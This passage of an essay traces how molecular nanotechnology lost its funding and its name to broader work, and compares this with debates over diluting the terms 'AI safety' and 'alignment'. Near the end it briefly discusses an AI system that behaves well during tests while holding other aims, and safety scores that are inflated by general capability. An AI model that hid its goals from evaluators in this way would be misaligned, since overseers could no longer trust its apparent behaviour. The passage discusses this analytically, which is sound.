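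The committee's conclusion was more about how well such systems would perform than whether they were possible. It said that the range of chemical reactions such a system could carry out, its error rates, its speed and its thermodynamic efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", so the complexity and perfection of the products were also uncertain. The committee added that no one could say which line of research would lead to systems much better than living cells. It advised funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that connected with the abstract models and guided the long-term vision.

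Drexler's supporters emphasised that the committee had recommended experiments and identified no fatal error in the physics, a real change from Smalley's position that the machines were impossible. Sceptics emphasised its finding that nobody could predict whether the machines would perform as claimed. Both readings are accurate but incomplete, because the committee would neither call the idea impossible nor accept Drexler's calculations as a forecast.

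The committee's advice on funding was less generous than it sounds, because the money would go to people who could already produce demonstrations. The standard was still reasonable, because the committee could not have learned from more simulations by the same small group how often a real tool puts an atom in the wrong place.

### What the agencies paid for

The Initiative did not respond with a programme of such experiments. From 2010 onwards, the agencies chose a few joint priorities for special attention, including solar energy, nanoelectronics, sensors and sustainable nanomanufacturing, but not molecular manufacturing.

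Drexler's supporters wrote their own research plan. The Foresight Institute and Battelle, a non-profit organisation that helps run several national laboratories, published *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap* in 2007. The Waitt Family Foundation helped fund it, and three national laboratories hosted the workshops. The plan described two routes. One would begin with DNA, proteins and other molecules that fold or assemble into exact shapes, and use them to build gradually better tools. The other would develop the scanning probe microscope, whose sharp tip can move individual atoms. The plan was close to the research agenda that Wu's clause would have required, but it had no government endorsement or budget.

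Adam Keiper's conclusion that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology needs some qualification. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated molecular gears made from carbon nanotubes. In 2001 the National Institute of Standards and Technology agreed to share the cost of work on miniature assembly systems at Zyvex, a Texas company founded to build an assembler. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts later paid for a small design study of self-replicating machines. These projects took Drexler's ideas seriously, but none tried to build a product by mechanosynthesis, and Zyvex's federal project dealt with parts far larger than molecules.

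Defence funding came closer to supporting mechanosynthesis. From about 2008 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported a group led by Zyvex that used a scanning tunnelling microscope to make patterns on silicon. The researchers cover the silicon with hydrogen and use the microscope's tip to knock hydrogen atoms off at chosen places. They then add a gas that reacts only where the silicon is bare. This is roughly half of mechanosynthesis, because the machine controls where the reaction happens but random motion still delivers the molecules. The technique has an immediate use in making experimental electronic devices.

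The Energy Department went furthest in adopting Drexler's vocabulary. In 2015 its advanced manufacturing office held a workshop on "atomically precise manufacturing", one of the names Drexler used for his proposal. The office then supported several small projects, partly in the hope of better membranes and more efficient industrial processes. Their funding was tiny compared with the Initiative's spending of well over a billion dollars a year.

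Keiper's claim is defensible if it means only that no agency funded a sustained effort to build Drexler's factory. Federal agencies did fund some of the tools and components that such an effort would need, but mostly for other reasons, and usually through companies or officials already interested in atomic precision.

In 2008 Britain's engineering research council awarded the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million to attempt mechanosynthesis, drawing on proposals by Freitas and Merkle for building diamond. Moriarty, a well-informed critic of Drexler's larger claims, was a good person to test them. His group found diamond surfaces difficult to work with and had more success with silicon, where it used the force of a microscope tip to flip pairs of surface atoms between two positions, a modest advance in surface science. One grant cannot settle how much difference a large American programme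 would have made, but it suggests that money alone would not have produced Drexler's proposed factory quickly.

Later official reviews of the Initiative did not return to the question. The 2013 review dealt mainly with planning, coordination and ways of measuring success. The 2016 review concentrated on manufacturing and on getting research into commercial use, and the 2020 review on competition with other countries, especially China. The reviewers did not have to look again, because the 2003 Act had ordered a "one-time study". No later panel was assigned to check whether anyone had done the experiments the 2006 committee wanted.

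### Measured against the committee's four unknowns

Researchers have now done some of those experiments. In 2003, a group at Osaka University used an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. That established the principle for one element on one surface. CBN Nano Technologies has since gone further, using designed molecules as tools.

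The company's results are more informative about some of the four quantities that the 2006 committee thought unpredictable than about others. The list of reactions has grown but is still short. Researchers can now measure error rates, and the first step in Cowie and colleagues' sequence failed about one time in fifteen. At that rate, a hundred-step sequence without error correction would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Drexler's factory needs far longer sequences, so it would require either much better tools or a reliable way to find and repair mistakes.

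Speed and efficiency remain almost untested. The company's laboratory apparatus was not designed for either, so its performance is a poor guide to what a purpose-built machine could do. The experiments do meet the 2006 committee's request for demonstrations tied to a theoretical model, though they came twenty years later and from a private company in Canada.

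## The case as a warning for AI safety

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, and the two discussed AI safety around 1990. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true. By then, a few people who worried about AI had begun to look to his field for lessons. Some thought he had needlessly made enemies of scientists in neighbouring fields. Others thought those scientists had taken his term, "nanotechnology", and the money that came with it. The first reading implies that a young field should welcome its neighbours, while the second implies that it should keep them out to protect its name.

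### Making enemies

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examines how young fields grow. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because good histories of them existed and partly because they resembled the small field of research on risks from advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy was supporting.

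Muehlhauser discussed molecular manufacturing alongside cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Advocates of both sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and disparaged the closest established field of science. Chemists and cryobiologists (who study living tissue at low temperatures) resented the publicity, and some wrongly believed it had brought in large sums of money. They then tried to shut the newcomers out. His examples of this come from cryonics, where, by one cryonicist's account, scientists threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

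The dates give his reading some support. The "nanoreligion" jibe of 1991 came a year before *Nanosystems*, although Drexler had published a short technical paper in 1981. But Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that the hostility made any difference, and he allowed that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth. He had also studied these two fields much more quickly than his main case, bioethics. Philosophers and theologians took over medical ethics from doctors who had largely neglected it, whereas chemists were already working on molecules.

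Clinton announced the Initiative nearly four years before President George W. Bush signed the 2003 Act, but Muehlhauser wrote that Bush created it in 2003. The later date makes Drexler's exclusion look like a result of his public exchange with Smalley, which appeared in December 2003, four years after Roco's group had settled on its definition.

### The accident proposal

In October 2017, Lee Sharkey's *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* proposed a remedy that suited the problem Muehlhauser had described, though it did not mention nanotechnology. Many AI researchers scoffed at existential risk, the possibility that AI might cause human extinction or permanently ruin civilisation. Sharkey wanted people who took this risk seriously to speak of "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The term would cover both a self-driving car's crash and the release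 of a superintelligent machine with a badly designed goal. Sceptics who dismissed the second possibility could still agree that accidents were worth preventing.

In the forum discussion of the post, a commenter objected that the wider term would invite relabelling, and called nanotechnology "a classic case of a diluted research path". The commenter predicted that once governments began to fund AI safety, computer science departments would rename their existing work, just as chemists had. Most robotics research, for example, could claim to prevent accidents because robots often bump into things. The commenter proposed the name "AI motivation", which would be harder to apply to existing work because most software has no motivations.

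Sharkey expected a shared category to have the opposite effect. Funders disliked the more speculative work on very advanced systems, so it would stay underfunded as a separate field but might receive some of the money raised for AI safety in general. Drexler's experience counts against this, since very little of the Initiative's tens of billions of dollars reached mechanosynthesis. But weak evidence for mechanosynthesis could also have kept the money away, so the precedent does not show that a broad category deprives its more ambitious members of funding.

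The dilution argument has stayed mostly in posts and comments of this kind, usually a few sentences long. Another commenter, quoting a review of Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, wondered whether similar "institutional sabotage" could happen to AI research, and thought it was probably too late. The comment was about AI research in general, not AI safety, so someone who feared AI might have welcomed the sabotage. The review put $500 million of nanotechnology funding "under Clinton in 1990", three years before he took office and a decade before the Initiative. This mistake, too, makes the story it appears in more plausible, because money that arrived in 1990 could have caused the broad usage that Drexler complained about in 1992.

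Longer comparisons of nanotechnology and AI tend to have another purpose. The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, for example, draws lessons from nanotechnology's early years about making a new technology safe as well as successful.

### Whose word was it?

A field is diluted when its name and money spread to work that does not serve its original goal. In nanotechnology, a broad name came first. A large new source of money followed, and plenty of easier work qualified for it, while the original goal went almost unfunded. Much of the evidence for anything similar in AI safety comes from writers who were not comparing the field to nanotechnology.

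In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, describes a similar change in the meaning of "AI safety", which he calls "dilution". He argues that researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction adopted the name around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. Yarin Gal, who also directed research at the institute, accepted "AI safety" as a label for his work but not "AI existential safety". People had popularised the longer phrase to resist the broadening that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

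If Krueger is right, the founders of AI safety broadened the meaning of their field's name themselves, which Drexler never did with "nanotechnology." This gained them allies, so they had little basis for objecting when those allies used the name.

Two recent academic papers dispute the idea that "safety" should refer especially to preventing extinction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) accept that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety" and that many researchers still use it, but they want those researchers to stop. They define the field as including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a terrorist attack or a biased hiring decision. They argue that this definition explains why such different kinds of research belong together and would lead people to judge each project on its merits. The boundaries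 of a field also affect who counts as an expert when governments ask for advice, so a narrow definition can leave no one to raise some real harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad in a different way from the Initiative's. A particle 30 nanometres across meets the Initiative's size limit whatever its purpose, but their definition depends on what the research is for. They would exclude, for example, a project on how technology could enable new forms of political representation. The weakness of this approach is that any computer scientist who wants a grant can add a sentence about preventing harm, and a funder then has to judge whether the work is likely to prevent any.

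Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, a much older field than AI safety. Engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words such as "bullying". They find that "safety" in AI has spread to milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing, and to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, so on their account people who fear extinction also helped widen the term.

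Anyone who calls extinction the original subject of AI safety and everything else dilution faces the same difficulty Drexler had with Taniguchi, who had used "nano-technology" for fine machining twelve years before *Engines of Creation*. Each group had attached a specific ambition to a general term that other people had good reason to use. But a project can still lose its support to neighbouring fields that have every right to the name.

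### Alignment becomes a product

Some researchers hoped that "alignment" would be more specific. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says they introduced it for the hard technical problem of making an AI system share a person's goals so fully that the person can safely let it act alone. Even then, usage varied. Paul Christiano, an early alignment researcher, used the word for getting a system to try to do what its operator wants. He later switched to "intent alignment" after a dispute over how broadly others used "alignment".

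The word "alignment" spread much further with large language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only to predict the next word of a text. It could translate "apple" into French if the user first typed a few other fruits with their translations, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Further training changed that, so people could use the model without clever prompts. Krueger remembers the problems his colleagues worked on going from being seen as nonsense to being central to AI "almost overnight". Many researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, which includes making them more capable.

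Presenting ordinary product work as safety research is the closest parallel to the window coatings. A critic writing in Reboot complained that alignment researchers were solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for", not human extinction. Fearnley and Habli warn of "safetywashing", a term they take from Richard Ren and colleagues for presenting general improvements in a model as progress in safety. For example, a company may report higher scores on a safety test only because its model is better overall.

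The comparison fails in one important respect. Chemists' coatings did not come from Drexler's work, and better coatings provided no evidence about whether a machine could place carbon atoms. But researchers worried about catastrophic risk, including Christiano, helped develop the training methods that made language models useful. Alignment researchers can now test their methods on those models, whereas Drexler's supporters had only calculations for most of thirty years.

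Customers have less reason, however, to pay for what Krueger calls assurance, which means finding out whether a system really has the goals it appears to have. Developers train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing goals into the program, and a system that has learned to behave well during tests may have other aims. Krueger thinks assurance may be much harder than alignment itself. When a company calls its model aligned, he writes, it means that the model seems to the company to be aligned.

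AI safety is also funded differently. Nanotechnology had one federal programme, and the budget office defined what agencies should count as nanotechnology. Philanthropists, companies and several governments have funded AI safety, and none of them can define the field for the others. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, Roco's old employer, started a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The Initiative, by comparison, spent $464 million in its first year. AI safety grants are unlikely to be large enough to make whole university departments change their names. Companies that need a dependable product probably do more to draw researchers towards easier work.

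### Two institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fearnley and Habli quote the institute's earlier description of its work, which included "societal harms" such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Ministers said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious dangers, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Five months later, the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

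Unlike nanotechnology, which kept its name while most of the money went to other work, the British institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of the work that people worried about catastrophe had wanted from it. It also removed some of the breadth that Fearnley and Habli describe, so if dilution was the problem, the renaming was more a remedy for it than a sign of it.

The American change is more ambiguous. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be industry's main contact for testing AI systems. The centre kept responsibility for risks involving cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and excessive regulation. The original goal may well have become less important, but this happened because a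 new administration had different priorities, not because researchers from neighbouring fields had moved in.

The breadth of the term "AI safety" may still have contributed. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology companies tied the term to "wokeness" to dismiss other concerns, including extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had often dealt with racial and gender bias. He is unsure how well the tactic worked, but a broad name evidently carries a political risk as well as a financial one, because opponents can attack the whole field through its least popular part. Nanotechnology's backers faced the reverse problem, since they wanted to distance themselves from Drexler's part of the field.

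### Has the goal been lost?

Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that federal nanotechnology money had not paid even for the exploratory experiments the 2006 reviewers wanted. Catastrophic risk from AI has not been neglected to that degree, and critics in universities more often complain that it gets too much attention. Fearnley and Habli quote Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's objection that the focus on existential risk has perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems. Both recent papers on the meaning of AI safety also quote a 2024 study of the field, which found that its practitioners generally wanted to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".

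Those practitioners have had dedicated funders, including Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser notes that philanthropists also kept molecular manufacturing alive, but it never attracted significant funding. Krueger himself thinks "AI safety" is again often used as shorthand for existential safety. He is more worried about "alignment", because each confusion over that word makes the situation look better than it is.

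The two technologies have also had different histories. Nobody has built Drexler's factory, so chemists could ignore it without consequence. Advanced AI did arrive, and it made people who had laughed at the problem of control take notice. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that superhuman AI agents would probably invent molecular manufacturing within a year or two. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI's success in designing proteins has already opened a path towards molecular machinery.

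This makes AI safety researchers less likely to forget their original goal, but the consequences would be worse if they did. The world went on much as before without a nanofactory, whereas companies will go on building systems that might cause a catastrophe even if researchers drift away from preventing one.

### Better off without the robots

Not everyone thinks nanotechnology's change of direction was a loss. In *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, a writer with a doctorate in the field argues that nanoscale research prospered because it could drop the image of tiny machines used to promote it to the public. Chemists learned to make quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres across whose size determines their colour, and television makers now use them in screens. In mRNA vaccines, lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny capsules of fat, carry the mRNA into cells. Few buyers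 of the screens or vaccines think of them as nanotechnology. Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, likewise describes a field that industry absorbed.

Researchers did relabel existing work as nanotechnology, and the essay gives examples from inside the field. Researchers in microfluidics, who study liquids in very narrow channels, began to call their subject nanofluidics when the prefix improved their chances of a grant. The department of nanotechnology where the writer studied as an undergraduate, founded in 2009, is now a department of metallurgical and materials engineering. In the essay's view, the fashion for nanotechnology did little harm, and the long-term public funding that came with it did a lot of good.

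The essay is generous with some of the credit it gives. It also includes silicon chips, although their makers were shrinking transistors decades before the Initiative, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, although it came out of research on bacterial immune systems. It treats Smalley's "fingers" argument as decisive, but the argument does not apply to the machines Drexler described. A better case for the change is that chemists reached part of Drexler's goal by other means. *The slow road to digital matter* cites Ben Feringa, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular motors, and Ned Seeman, who founded the field of building designed structures from DNA. Both learned from biology how to make things with atomic precision without a factory of rigid machine parts.

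The essay applies its lesson to the AI industry, not to AI safety, and doubts that AI can shed its image so easily, because ChatGPT is both the public's picture of AI and the product being sold. Someone might extend the lesson to safety research and advise researchers to talk less about extinction and work on making systems reliable. That advice is sound only if reliability today helps prevent disaster later. Quantum dots are useful even if no one ever builds a nanofactory, but a training method that makes a chatbot well behaved may fail on a much more capable system, and until someone solves Krueger's assurance problem, developers may be unable to tell whether it has failed.
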